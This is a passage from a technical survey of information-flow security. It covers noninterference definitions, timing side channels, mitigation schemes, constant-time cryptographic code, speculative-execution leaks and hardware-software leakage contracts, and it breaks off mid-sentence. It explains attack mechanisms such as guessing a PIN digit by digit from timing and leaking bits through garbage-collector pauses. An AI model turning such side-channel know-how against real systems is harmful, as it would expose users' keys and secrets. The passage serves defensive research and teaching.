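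Even ordinary multi-execution takes a lot of computation when there are many labels. Two labels require two runs, but a label often names a set of people, and n people form 2ⁿ sets. Algehed and Flanagan give a version that runs only the combinations of labels present in the input. With separately labelled data from 20 people, that can still require about a million runs.

They prove that no mechanism that can only run the program on test inputs can avoid exponential growth. If a mechanism makes only polynomially many tests, then in a large enough group there is some subset S of people whose exact combination it never tests. Consider a program that outputs 1, visible to anyone cleared for S, only if the input has data from exactly the people in S.

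- On data from the whole group, the tests cannot distinguish this program from a secure one that never outputs anything. The mechanism must preserve that secure program, so it outputs nothing.
- On data from S alone, the tests cannot distinguish it from a secure program that outputs 1 whenever everyone in S has contributed. The mechanism therefore outputs 1.

An observer cleared for S sees the same input in both cases but different outputs, so the mechanism leaks.

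This proof might not cover mechanisms that can read the source code. But Algehed and Flanagan show that any secure mechanism that is transparent for monotonically terminating programs can be converted into multi-execution by running the mechanism, noting which labels appear in its output, and running the original program once for each label. The result is at most polynomially slower than the mechanism itself. They conjecture, but have not proved, that efficient transparent enforcement is impossible for these mechanisms too. Multi-execution remains practical when there are few labels.

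### Why tools accept the weaker guarantee

Moore and colleagues wrote in 2012 that Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Ada ignore progress leaks in order to accept useful programs. They attributed the general preference for weaker definitions to imprecise enforcement rather than to a belief that the leaks are harmless.

The imprecision is easy to see in a monitor, which tracks labels while the program runs. Bay and Askarov describe one that never lowers pc on its own. It stops the program `(if h then skip else skip); l := 0` at the assignment, although both branches finish immediately. After one branch on a secret, the rest of the program can have no public effects, a problem known as pc creep. Exceptions make pc creep worse. Bay and Askarov cite Chandra and Franz, who wanted their information-flow system for Java to lower pc only when doing so revealed nothing. Because almost any bytecode instruction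 can throw an exception, Chandra and Franz ended up ignoring the leaks that unchecked exceptions cause.

The Civitas audit supports the consensus that termination-insensitive noninterference is enough for trusted code, whose authors aren't trying to leak secrets by making the program hang. But it also weakens the case for accepting only that guarantee. If simple arithmetic can prove that nearly every relevant loop terminates, it is reasonable to require that proof for a voting system.

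When code is untrusted, the attacker writes the loops, so evidence about how programmers normally write them is useless, as is a checker that accepts the counting loop. A tool that stops some harmless programs is the better choice for such code.

### Programs that mix trusted and untrusted code

Bay and Askarov start from progress-sensitive security and let the programmer relax it one block at a time. Their example is a web page with a third-party news widget. The widget downloads the news on every tenth call and then looks up the user's favourite topic, which must stay secret from the news server. The call counter is also sensitive, and the download may block forever. A progress-sensitive tool would therefore reject the widget, while a progress-insensitive tool would accept it but would also accept a widget that hangs on particular topics.

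At the end of a `tini` block, named after termination-insensitive noninterference, the monitor lowers pc again, which declassifies the fact that the block finished. To use the block, a program needs an authority, a value that specifies whose secrets the block may release. The programmer can also restrict an authority so that it permits progress leaks but not the direct release of data.

In the example, the trusted page runs the widget in a block with authority over data labelled NEWS, while the user's topic is labelled ALICE. The widget may hang because of its counter. If the widget branches on the topic, pc rises to include ALICE, and the authority is too weak to lower it at the end of the block, so the monitor stops the program. The observer sees no further output whether the widget loops forever or reaches the end of the block.

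In the formal condition, ordinary visible events must meet the progress-sensitive definition. The end of a `tini` block need only meet the progress-insensitive one, but it may reveal only what the authority covers. Jif and the operating system HiStar already had ways to lower pc, but they had no security condition describing what these could leak.

Bay and Askarov built the blocks into Troupe, a research language that is otherwise progress-sensitive. One Troupe program of about 500 lines uses them nine times, so the programmer has few places to review. Each block still needs careful review, because the condition doesn't limit how much a block can leak within its authority. If the page ran the widget with authority over ALICE, a malicious widget could use hangs to reveal the user's topic.

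## Programs whose running time depends on secrets

Termination-sensitive noninterference treats an output that arrives after a millisecond the same as one that arrives after a week, because both eventually arrive. An observer with a clock can tell them apart. To cover this observer, a definition can record each low output together with the time at which it appears. A program then satisfies timing-sensitive noninterference if

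> from any two low-equivalent starting states, it produces the same low outputs at the same times.

If every test and every command takes one unit of time, the program `(if h > 0 then (skip; skip) else skip); output 0` produces its output at time 4 when `h` is positive and at time 3 otherwise. Both branches finish, so the program satisfies the termination-sensitive definition but violates the timing-sensitive one. Any program that violates the termination-sensitive definition also violates the timing-sensitive one. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf (2011) point out in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* that a secret that decides whether an output appears also decides when it appears, because "never" counts as a possible time.

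A timing leak is external if someone outside the program measures the delay, which is possible even in a program without threads. It is internal if threads inside the program race and the result depends on a secret. Suppose one thread sets `l := 1`, after a long computation if the secret `h` is positive and immediately otherwise, while another waits a moderate time and sets `l := 2`. The later assignment determines the final value, so `l` ends as 1 if `h` is positive and 2 otherwise. The observer can detect the delay by reading `l`, without a clock.

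### A PIN check that stops early

A PIN check has to reveal whether a guess is right, so strict noninterference would reject it. A sensible policy permits that one fact and nothing else. No Starch Press' *Hardware Hacking Handbook* uses a safe with a four-digit PIN to show how much more a clock can reveal. Suppose the safe compares digits from left to right and stops at the first mismatch:

```
for i = 1 to 4 do
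    if guess[i] != pin[i] then return 0;
return 1
```

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker who learns only "right" or "wrong" needs about 5,000 guesses on average. But the loop runs one more round for each matching digit, so the running time shows how many leading digits match. The attacker can therefore find the digits one at a time, with at most ten guesses per digit, or 40 in total.

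If the PIN is 7294, the attacker tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until the eighth guess, 7000, takes longer. Two more guesses reach 7200, nine more reach 7290, and four more reach 7294. The safe opens on the 23rd guess.

The wrong guess 0000 removes one PIN from the knowledge set of an observer without a clock, but an observer with a clock can tell if the mismatch was at the first digit, which removes all 1,000 PINs that start with 0. Longer codes give little protection, because an n-digit code takes at most 10n guesses instead of 10ⁿ, or at most 120 for a 12-digit code.

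MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes a router whose password check stopped at the first wrong character, and a Java framework that checked message signatures with an ordinary string comparison. Quarkslab's *How a security anomaly was accidentally found in an EAL6 JavaCard* describes a milder leak in a smart card whose response time revealed the length of the PIN. The testers found no timing difference that depended on the digits.

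Varying network delays make small timing differences hard to measure from a distance. In PortSwigger's *New hacking technique overcomes ‘network jitter’ issue*, the researcher Tom Van Goethem explains how an attacker can avoid this problem by putting two requests in a single network packet, so that they reach the server together, and checking which reply comes back first. This detects differences as small as 100 nanoseconds. The smallest difference the researchers had seen in an ordinary timing attack over the internet was 10 microseconds, a hundred times larger. The attacker doesn't need an accurate clock, because only the order of the replies matters.

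### What counts as time

A timing-sensitive definition needs a rule for how long each step takes. Kashyap and colleagues sort earlier definitions by this rule:

- If every step takes zero time, the definition is timing-insensitive.
- If every step takes one unit, the definition is weakly timing-sensitive. The observer can count steps but cannot see how long each one takes.
- If the time of a step depends on the state of the machine, including its caches and branch predictors, the definition is strongly timing-sensitive. The observer has a real clock.

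Their example for the difference between step counts and real time is

`(if h then a := b else a := c); l := 0`

where `a` is high. Both branches take the same number of steps, so the program is secure under the weak definition. But the processor may be able to fetch `b` faster than `c`, and the assignment to `l` would then happen at a time that depends on `h`.

They divide termination-sensitive definitions in a similar way. Weak definitions cover secret computations that hang, and strong ones also cover those that make public code fail, for instance by using up the memory it needs.

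They argue that preventing published attacks requires the strong guarantees, but most of the formal definitions they surveyed were weak. They knew of only one earlier work that formalised strong timing, and none that formalised strong termination. A proof of "timing-sensitive" security may therefore give no guarantee against an observer who can measure a program's running time.

Many researchers still leave time out of their definitions. For example, *Type-Based Enforcement of Non-Interference for Choreographic Programming* (2026) presents a termination-insensitive type system for choreographic programs, each of which describes the interactions of several machines. The paper suggests adding costs or times to the language's semantics when side channels matter. That extension would still cover only the costs that the semantics includes.

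Other researchers model time explicitly but require a weaker property than noninterference. *Execution-Time Opacity Logic* (2026) provides a logic and a model checker for systems with clocks, and uses a cash machine as its case study. Broadly, a system has execution-time opacity if an observer who sees only how long a run takes can never be certain that the system visited a secret state.

A well-designed kernel can provably eliminate leaks through stored data, but Cock, Ge and colleagues considered timing channels beyond the reach of formal analysis at the time. They therefore measured these channels on seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, and collected 2,000 hours of observations.

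### Padding the branches

The simplest way to eliminate timing leaks is to forbid programs from branching or looping on secrets. Johan Agat's transformation, published in 2000, instead makes the branches take equal time. Chalmers' *An Interpreter Secure for Timing Leaks* describes his tool, which starts from a program already secure against direct leaks. Barthe, Rezk and Warnier explain that the method inserts dummy assignments and dummy branching instructions.

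Suppose `h`, `x` and `t` are high, and multiplication takes longer than addition:

```
if h = 1 then x := x * y
else x := x + 1;
output 0
```

The output appears later when `h` is 1. The transformation adds a dummy copy of each branch to the other. Here `t` is a spare variable that the rest of the program never reads:

```
if h = 1 then (x := x * y; t := x + 1)
else (t := x * y; x := x + 1);
output 0
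```

Both branches now do one multiplication and one addition, in the same order. The final value of `x` is the same as before. If a multiplication takes three units and an addition takes one, each branch takes four units whatever the secret is. Padding therefore slows even the slower branch, because it now also runs a copy of the faster one.

Barthe and colleagues use transactions instead of dummy assignments. The program runs both branches and keeps the effects of only the correct one. Their method works with any technique for establishing termination-insensitive noninterference.

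Neither method works for loops whose conditions depend on secrets. The number of iterations of `while h > 0 do h := h - 1` depends on `h`, and the loop has no second branch to copy. To hide `h`, the program would always have to run as many iterations as the largest possible secret requires, and there may be no largest secret. According to Kashyap and colleagues, Hedin and Sands allowed such loops, but only by restricting what public code could do afterwards.

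Padding can also fail on a real processor. The two branches are at different places in memory, so the processor may have the instructions for one branch in its cache but have to fetch those for the other. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2012), in *Language-Based Control and Mitigation of Timing Channels*, criticised earlier language-based methods for ignoring the instruction cache. According to Chalmers, timing differences from caches alone are large enough to leak several bits per minute over the internet. At three bits per minute, a 50-bit credit card number would take about 17 minutes to leak.

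### Scheduling the copies in secure multi-execution

In secure multi-execution, the copies for different labels share a machine, so the timing of the low copy's outputs may depend on secrets that copy never receives. The guarantee depends on how the scheduler divides the machine's time.

Suppose two copies alternate on one processor, the high copy goes first, and the low copy prints after ten of its own steps. If the high copy stops after one step, the low copy has the processor to itself and prints at step 11. If the high copy runs forever, the low copy gets only every second step and prints at step 20. The observer can therefore learn whether the secret computation stopped. The scheduler can prevent this leak by idling during a finished copy's turns, so that the low copy always prints at step 20.

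Kashyap and colleagues compare several schedulers. In their results, they distinguish ordered labels, such as public and army, from unordered ones, such as army and navy, where neither side may read the other's secrets.

| Scheduler | Ordered labels | Unordered labels | Can a hung low copy block higher ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the lowest unfinished copy to the end | Strong | Insensitive | Yes |
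| Alternates among unfinished copies | Insensitive | Insensitive | No |
| Alternates among all copies, including finished ones | Weak | Weak | No |
| Starts a copy when all those below it have finished, and keeps the number of turns fixed | Strong | Weak | Yes |

Devriese and Piessens had given a security proof for the scheduler that finishes the lowest copy first. Kashyap and colleagues found that for ordered labels the scheduler is more secure than claimed, because no high copy runs until the low one has finished, so a high copy cannot disturb the low copy's cache or use up its memory. But the claim was wrong for unordered labels, such as army and navy. The scheduler has to run one of those copies first, and if it starts with the army copy, the navy can learn how long that copy took.

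Devriese and Piessens ran the copies in parallel in their JavaScript implementation. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that this gives no timing guarantee if the copies share a processor. If each copy has its own core, as Devriese and Piessens intended, the guarantee is at most weak, because the copies may still affect one another through shared hardware.

Kashyap and colleagues designed the scheduler in the last row. It gives the strongest guarantees of those they compared, but a low copy that never finishes prevents higher copies from starting. Alternating among all copies avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee, which answers a question Devriese and Piessens had left open. None of these schedulers combines strong security with guaranteed progress for every copy.

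### Releasing outputs on a predicted schedule

Eliminating a timing leak can have serious drawbacks. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a program that must take the same time on every dataset. Such a program must either discard some data or reveal an upper limit on the dataset's size, and fast computations must be delayed to take as long as the slowest possible one.

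Mitigation allows some leakage but limits it, for example by adding random delays. According to *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), random delays work only for specific workloads, and attackers can build timing channels that still work despite them.

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a method that provably limits how much information leaks through timing. A mitigator sits between the program and the observer and holds each output until a predicted time. If the program has no output ready by then, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

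Suppose the mitigator first schedules one release per second and doubles the interval after each miss. The program's outputs are ready at 0.4, 1.7, 4.5 and 5 seconds.

1. The mitigator releases the first output at 1 second and the second at 2 seconds.
2. At 3 seconds nothing is ready, so the interval becomes 2 seconds.
3. The mitigator releases the third output at 5 seconds and the fourth at 7 seconds.

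The observer learns from the miss at 3 seconds that the third output wasn't ready by then. The release at 5 seconds shows only that it became ready in the next two seconds. The observer would have seen the same thing whether it was ready at 3.1 or 4.9 seconds.

Counting the different timings that an observer could see by time T is enough to bound the total leak, with time measured in units of the first interval.

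The mitigator discovers a miss only after waiting a full interval. The first k misses therefore take at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 units,

so by time T there can be at most log₂(T + 1) misses. Between misses, the schedule fixes every release time, so the times of the misses determine the whole timing pattern. Each possible miss either happens at one of T times or does not happen, which gives T + 1 options. The number of patterns is at most (T + 1) raised to the power log₂(T + 1). The leak in bits is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number:

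leak by time T ≤ (log₂(T + 1))².

Zhang and colleagues state this limit as O(log² T) bits. The squared logarithm grows much more slowly than T.

With T = 1,023, there can be at most ten misses, so the limit is 10² = 100 bits. Later intervals are longer, so later misses have fewer options. The first miss has at most 1,024, the second at most 512, and the tenth only 2, which lowers the limit to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 bits. Without mitigation, an observer who could see whether an output appeared in each of the 1,023 units might learn up to 1,023 bits.

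If the first interval is one millisecond, the careful count gives a limit of about 360 bits after a day and 626 after a year. Without mitigation, a program that signals one bit per millisecond could leak more than 86 million bits in a day. But the limit passes 128 bits after about 46 seconds, so it alone cannot guarantee that an encryption key stays secret.

Leaking this much slows a program down. After 20 misses, the interval is over 17 minutes. Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators can keep leakage within any chosen limit if the user accepts a large enough loss of performance.

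A fixed schedule works badly for a server that is idle because nobody has sent a request. The mitigator would count the silence as a series of misses. In 2011, Zhang, Askarov and Myers therefore extended the method to let predictions depend on any public information, such as when requests arrive. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* identifies three remaining problems:

- Predictive mitigation does not directly address internal timing.
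- The workload of a virtual machine is hard to predict.
- The mitigator cannot tell which delays depend on secrets, so it also slows down programs whose timing is harmless.

If the possible running times are known in advance, a designer can choose which ones to make equal. Suppose four equally likely secrets lead to running times of 1, 2, 10 and 11 seconds, so the observer learns two bits. Delaying the 1-second run to 2 seconds and the 10-second run to 11 adds half a second on average and leaves one bit of leakage. Delaying every run to 11 seconds removes the leak but adds five seconds on average. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) studies this choice for larger sets of running times. Finding the best fixed assignment of delays is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so the researchers approximate the best assignment.

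### Mitigating only the code that needs it

An external mitigator sees only outputs, but a programming language can track which delays depend on secrets. Zhang and colleagues built a type system that gives each command two timing labels, one for what its starting time may reveal and one for its finishing time. A program may assign to a low variable only when the current time depends on low data alone. Their example is a web login in which the validity of a username is secret:

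```
(name, pass) := input;
if exists(name) then check(name, pass);
public := 1
```

The password check takes time, so the last assignment happens later for valid usernames. The type checker therefore rejects the program. The programmer can fix it with a `mitigate` command:

```
mitigate(1, S) {
    (name, pass) := input;
    if exists(name) then check(name, pass)
};
public := 1
```

Here 1 is the initial time estimate and `S` is the secret label. The system runs the block and waits until the predicted time before it continues. If the block takes longer than predicted, the system lengthens the prediction. The programmer accepts a limited timing leak at a marked place in the code, just as a programmer who declassifies data accepts its release.

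Zhang and colleagues prove that a well-typed program without `mitigate` leaks nothing through timing if the hardware meets their requirements. A program that uses `mitigate` leaks at most the logarithm of the number of possible sequences of `mitigate` block durations.

Suppose a block takes between 1 and 1,000 units, and its padded duration is always a power of two. There are 11 possible durations, from 1 to 1,024, so one run leaks at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If the system reset its prediction after each run, 100 runs could leak about 346 bits. If it keeps each longer prediction for later runs, the durations can never decrease, so there are only about 4.7 × 10¹³ possible sequences and the 100 runs leak at most about 45 bits.

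The hardware requirements deal with leaks like this one:

```
if secret1 then secret2 := public1
else secret2 := public2;
public3 := public1
```

If `secret1` is true, the processor has just loaded `public1` into its cache, so the last line may run faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the cache and other hidden hardware state into public and secret parts. Each command has a read label, which limits the parts that can affect its speed, and a write label, which limits the parts it can change. A command whose write label is secret cannot change the public part.

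They tested the design on a simulated processor with a partitioned cache. They tried 100 pairs of usernames and passwords in the login program, and the response time no longer depended on whether a username was valid. The reported overhead was about 20%. In a second test, mitigation also removed the measured leak from a program that decrypts messages with RSA. These results show that the approach can have acceptable overhead, but only on hardware that keeps the two parts of the cache separate.

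### Leaks through the garbage collector

Programs also share resources that the language hides from them. In languages such as Java, a garbage collector finds memory that the program can no longer reach and makes it available again. The program pauses while this happens. Pedersen and Askarov (2017), in *From trash to treasure*, showed how secret code can use these pauses to send information to public code. One of their attacks works like this:

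```
if h > 0 then (b := new int[size1]; b := null);
before := time();
c := new int[size2];
after := time()
```

Suppose the garbage collector starts when allocations exceed 100 MB, the first array takes 60 MB, and the second takes 50 MB. If `h` is positive, the second allocation brings the total to 110 MB and triggers a collection. Otherwise the total is only 50 MB, and the allocation finishes quickly. The difference between `after` and `before` reveals whether `h` is positive.

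The program never times the secret branch. That branch changes only `b`, a high variable, and nothing in the program text connects `h` to the later allocation, so an ordinary information-flow checker would accept the program. The two are connected only through the memory manager, which a typical model of the programming language omits.

In another version, the collector always runs, but the attacker makes the number of large arrays still reachable, one or two, depend on a secret bit. Java's copying collector moves all reachable data to a new area, so it takes longer with two arrays than with one.

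Repeating this once per bit is not enough to leak a whole number, because each collection leaves new data in memory and changes the starting conditions for the next. Pedersen and Askarov repeated the allocation 10 to 20 times per bit, ignored the attempts that did not trigger a collection, and averaged the rest, reading a long average as 1 and a short one as 0.

On a laptop with a 3.1 GHz processor, the attack leaked 0.98 bytes per second. At that rate, leaking a 32-bit number takes about four seconds and a 128-bit key about 16 seconds. The attacks worked on two of Java's garbage collectors and on the V8 JavaScript engine in Node.js.

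Removing the program's access to a clock does not stop the attack. In a further experiment, a server sent one message before the allocation and another afterwards, and the client measured the time between them. The client could detect the difference over an internal network with a round-trip delay of 0.5 milliseconds.

Information can also flow through the garbage collector in the other direction, when secret code triggers the collection of public data. Pedersen and Askarov's defence therefore forbids the collector from reclaiming secret allocations while public code runs, or public allocations while secret code runs. They prove that this rule, combined with an ordinary information-flow type system, closes the channel.

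The type system alone would not be enough. Pedersen and Askarov note that existing information-flow tools run on ordinary language runtimes, which are vulnerable to attacks that exploit the timing of garbage collection. Their model of a programming language includes the garbage collector and a command for reading the time, but deliberately isolates garbage collection from other timing channels, so the proof does not cover leaks through the processor's caches.

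## Constant-time code and what processors reveal

Zhang and colleagues needed a partitioned cache for their guarantee. The authors of cryptographic libraries have to protect keys on ordinary processors, so they use a programming discipline called constant time. Under its rules, a program may not use a secret

- to decide a branch or the length of a loop,
- to compute a memory address, or
- as an operand of an instruction whose speed depends on its operands, such as division on some processors.

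The name "constant-time" is misleading, because the discipline restricts how data flows rather than how long a program takes, as *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) points out. A constant-time program may take longer to encrypt a long message than a short one if the length is public.

Constant time is noninterference for an observer who sees a leakage trace. The trace lists every branch the program takes and every address it reads or writes, but not the data at those addresses. A program is constant-time if

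> any two runs that agree on all public inputs produce the same leakage trace.

Definitions differ on the third rule. In *Binsec/Rel* (2022), the basic constant-time model exposes only branches and addresses, but some definitions also expose the operands of variable-time instructions.

Real attackers measure running time, and the trace is a substitute for that measurement. A cache's contents depend on which addresses the program has accessed, not on the values stored there. If the trace determines the running time, equal traces imply equal times, and the programmer doesn't have to model the cache. But this condition is an assumption about the processor, and no proof about the program can establish it.

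### Removing a secret branch

Suppose `bit` is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

`if bit = 1 then r := x else r := y`

The branch reveals `bit`. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, describe the usual remedy, which replaces the branch with arithmetic:

```
mask := 0 - bit;
r := (x and mask) or (y and (not mask))
```

In fixed-width binary arithmetic, `0 - 1` gives all ones. With four-bit values `x = 1100` and `y = 1010`, setting `bit` to 1 makes the mask 1111 and the result 1100, while setting it to 0 makes the mask 0000 and the result 1010. Both runs execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses.

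A table lookup such as `r := table[h]` leaks too, because the address depends on `h`. A constant-time version reads every entry and uses masks to keep the right one, so a 256-entry table takes 256 reads instead of one.

Caches hide part of an address, but not enough to make the lookup safe. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a cache that loads memory in 32-byte blocks. An observer cannot distinguish addresses within a block, which hides the lowest five bits of the address. If each table entry takes one byte, the 256 entries fill eight blocks, and the observer still learns three of the eight bits of `h`.

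### Leaks outside the trace

Since 2018, researchers have recovered secrets from constant-time code in at least three ways that the leakage trace does not cover.

Spectre exploits speculative execution. A processor often has to wait for data from memory before it can determine which way a branch goes, so it predicts the outcome and starts executing that path. If the prediction was wrong, the processor restores its registers and memory but not its cache. The cache may then reveal addresses from a path that the program never took, and the leakage trace doesn't include those addresses. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could use this to read arbitrary memory from a victim's process. The paper reported the weakness in Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are in billions of devices.

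Modern processors adjust their clock frequency according to how much power they are using, and power use depends on the data. Two runs with identical instructions and addresses can therefore take different times because they process different values. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues exploited this in *Hertzbleed*. By timing responses remotely, without measuring power, they recovered complete keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a key-exchange scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The Hertzbleed website lists confirmed cases on several generations of Intel and AMD processors and cites an Intel advisory that all Intel processors are affected.

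GoFetch, a 2024 attack, exploits the prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors, which loads data into the cache before the program requests it. Most prefetchers predict the next address from earlier ones. This one also examines the data itself, and if a value looks like an address, it may load whatever is stored there. A secret can therefore affect the cache even if the program never uses it as an address. The attack recovered keys from constant-time implementations of RSA, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and the post-quantum schemes Kyber and Dilithium.

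Adding more addresses to the trace can cover Spectre. Hertzbleed and GoFetch are harder to cover because they depend on the values a program processes. If the trace listed all of those values, no program that encrypts with a secret key would count as constant-time.

### Speculative noninterference

To define security against Spectre, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, compare what a program leaks with and without speculation. A program satisfies speculative noninterference if

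> any two runs from low-equivalent starts that have the same leakage trace without speculation also have the same trace with it.

The speculative trace includes the branches and addresses on mispredicted paths. Consider this program, in which `y` is public and `A` has `size` entries:

```
if y < size then
    x := A[y];
    temp := B[x * 64]
```

Suppose `size` is 4, `y` is 5, and the out-of-bounds location `A[5]` holds a secret. Without speculation, the check fails and the program reads neither array, so the trace is the same for every secret. If the processor wrongly predicts the check will succeed, it reads the secret and uses it to choose an entry of `B`. It reads `B[0]` if the secret is 0 and `B[64]` if it is 1. The speculative traces differ, so the program violates the definition.

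Speculative noninterference rules out only the leaks that speculation adds. A program that branches on a secret can satisfy it, because its ordinary traces already differ. Cryptographic code must therefore also be constant-time, which makes the ordinary traces equal. Speculative noninterference then makes the speculative traces equal too. The combined requirement is called speculative constant time.

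A checker also needs a model of which branches the processor will mispredict, but manufacturers do not publish the designs of their predictors. Guarnieri and colleagues assume that the processor mispredicts every branch and follows each wrong path for a limited number of steps, 200 in their tests.

Nested branches complicate this assumption. If the processor mispredicts an outer branch and then an inner one, it may use up its remaining steps on harmless code and never reach a leak that it would have reached by predicting the inner branch correctly. The model therefore doesn't count steps on the wrong inner path against the outer branch's limit. With this change, the researchers prove that a program that passes the check is secure for every predictor with the same step limit.

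"Spectector: Principled Detection of Speculative Information Flows" tests its tool on 240 small programs, made by compiling 15 known Spectre examples with three compilers and various settings. The tool found every known leak, some new ones, and places where compilers had added unnecessary protection.

It also proved that one defence, speculative load hardening, secures the basic example. The compiler adds a mask that has no effect when the bounds check succeeds. When the check fails, the mask sets every bit of the offset into `B` to one, so a mispredicted run reads the same address whatever the secret is. The proof assumes an observer who sees only branches and addresses, so it does not cover Hertzbleed or GoFetch.

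### Hardware-software contracts

Kocher and colleagues argued that a lasting solution requires instruction sets to specify what processors may leak. An instruction set defines what each instruction computes, but traditionally not what it reveals. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, propose a formal way to add this. A contract assigns each run a trace of permitted leaks, and a processor satisfies the contract if

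> any two runs of a program with the same contract trace look the same to an observer of the hardware.

The programmer proves that low-equivalent initial states produce the same contract trace. The processor's designer proves that equal contract traces give equal hardware observations, which the programmer would otherwise have to assume. Together, the two proofs establish noninterference on the real processor.

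Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The observer sees when each instruction finishes. The processor satisfies a contract that exposes the whole divisor, and also a more precise one that exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. It does not satisfy a contract that exposes only the number being divided. The extra precision matters to programmers because a program whose secret divisor always lies between 2 and 9 is secure under the precise contract but not under the one that exposes the whole divisor.

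Guarnieri and colleagues build four main contracts from two choices:

| What the contract exposes | On the program's actual path | On mispredicted paths too |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses | The traditional constant-time assumption. A simple processor without speculation satisfies it. | Speculative processors satisfy it in the researchers' model. |
| Loaded values as well | Protects data that only a mispredicted path would load. | Gives no confidentiality to any data the processor loads. |

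They also examined proposed processors that delay speculative loads or track the data those loads return. These processors satisfy the contract in the lower left, which is enough for sandboxing, where the aim is to stop untrusted code from reading memory outside its own region. If the code checks its array bounds, the path it actually takes never loads anything from outside that region.

But the same contract doesn't protect a cryptographic program, because the program has to load its key on its actual execution path. The proposed processors still violate the traditional constant-time contract, so cryptographic code needs further checks or barriers against speculation even on hardware with these defences.

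A contract also depends on its model of the hardware observer. In Reineke's framework, the observer can inspect the processor at every clock cycle, but the model doesn't include how long a cycle lasts. Hertzbleed exploits changes in that length. A processor could therefore satisfy a contract for an observer who counts cycles and still leak to one who measures elapsed time.

### Checking processors against contracts

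Verification tools have proved that a few simple open-source processors, including Ibex, which executes instructions in order, satisfy their contracts. Reineke concludes that these techniques do not yet scale to complex commercial processors.

Another approach is to work out the contract from the processor. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents LeaSyn, which runs pairs of test cases that differ in one possible source of leakage and records which pairs an attacker could distinguish. It uses the results to choose a contract from a template of possible leaks, then verifies that the processor satisfies it. LeaSyn's contracts are provably sound, but according to Reineke, their precision depends on the intuition of the people who design the template.

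MALCOS, the tool from *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026), starts with an empty contract and uses existing testing tools for x86 and ARM processors to look for leaks that the contract doesn't cover. It extends the contract to cover the leaks it finds, then tests again. The method needs no template, and outside researchers can use it on commercial processors because it doesn't require access to the processor's design. However, a finite number of tests cannot prove that no leaks remain.

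Testing can also begin before anyone manufactures the chip. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests designs against the traditional constant-time contract and the contract for secure speculation. *AMuLeT* (2025) applies contract testing at the design stage to proposed defences against speculative leaks. Finding a leak this early is especially useful because the designers can still change the hardware.

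Manufacturers have begun to offer narrower promises. ARM and Intel provide modes in which certain instructions take the same time regardless of the data they process, and RISC-V has proposed extensions with a similar guarantee. These modes and extensions do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution. Reineke considers it an open question how to express these promises precisely as contracts.

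### Compilers that undo the protection

A proof about source code can fail even on a processor that satisfies its contract, because the processor runs the compiler's output. An ordinary compiler has to preserve a program's results, but not its leakage trace. It may turn the masked version of the earlier example back into a branch, since both compute the same `r`.

Schneider and colleagues found this in HACL*, a cryptographic library whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks. Some versions of the LLVM compiler recognised the mask arithmetic as a choice between two values and replaced it with code that breaks the constant-time rules. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, the new code branched on the secret condition. For two other processor types, it used the condition to calculate the address of the chosen value.

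In the Botan library, the source code always performed an exclusive-or with a value that might be zero. The compiled program skipped the operation when the value was zero, which introduced a branch on secret data.

The researchers tested eight libraries with many versions of LLVM and GCC, another widely used compiler, on six processor architectures. They tried to exclude leaks that were already in the source code. Of 5,716 compiled binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Not every such operation lets an attacker recover a key, but the tool may have missed others because it compared only eight runs per target. Leaks were more common on less popular architectures, and turning off optimisation reduced but did not eliminate them.

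One response is to check the compiled program instead of the source. *DALC-CT* (2026) compares the instructions a compiled program executes for different secret inputs, so it catches changes made during optimisation.

Another approach is to have the compiler add the protection. With *VellSSLH* (2026), programmers label the inputs of constant-time C code as public or secret, and a modified LLVM compiler adds defences against Spectre. The compiler protects only values that are normally public but may become secret after a misprediction, and only before the program uses them in a way an observer could detect. Values that are always secret need no masking during arithmetic, because constant-time code never uses them as addresses or branch conditions.

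*FreeSBee* (2026) uses a compiler extension to remove timing differences caused by branches in C code. Its developers dealt with cache leaks partly by hand and left out instructions whose speed depends on their operands. They suggest the compiler could replace such instructions if it had a specification of how long each one takes. Reineke notes that manufacturers do not publish enough processor detail to guarantee security, so for most commercial chips the compiler would have to rely on measurements.

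## Schedulers and probabilistic leaks in concurrent programs

In a program with several threads, the scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. Its choices therefore affect how much an internal timing leak, in which threads race to write to a low variable, reveals to an observer without a clock. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, give an example in which `h` is 0 or 1 and `work` is a slow computation that never assigns to `l`:

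```
Thread A:  (if h = 1 then (work; work)); l := 1
Thread B:  work; l := 0
```

Either thread can finish last whatever the secret `h` is, so `l` can end as either 0 or 1. But thread A has twice as much work as thread B when `h` is 1 and almost none when `h` is 0, so `l` usually ends up equal to `h`.

### Comparing possible outcomes

The two-run definition doesn't suit this program, because two runs with the same secret may already give different results. Possibilistic noninterference compares sets of results instead:

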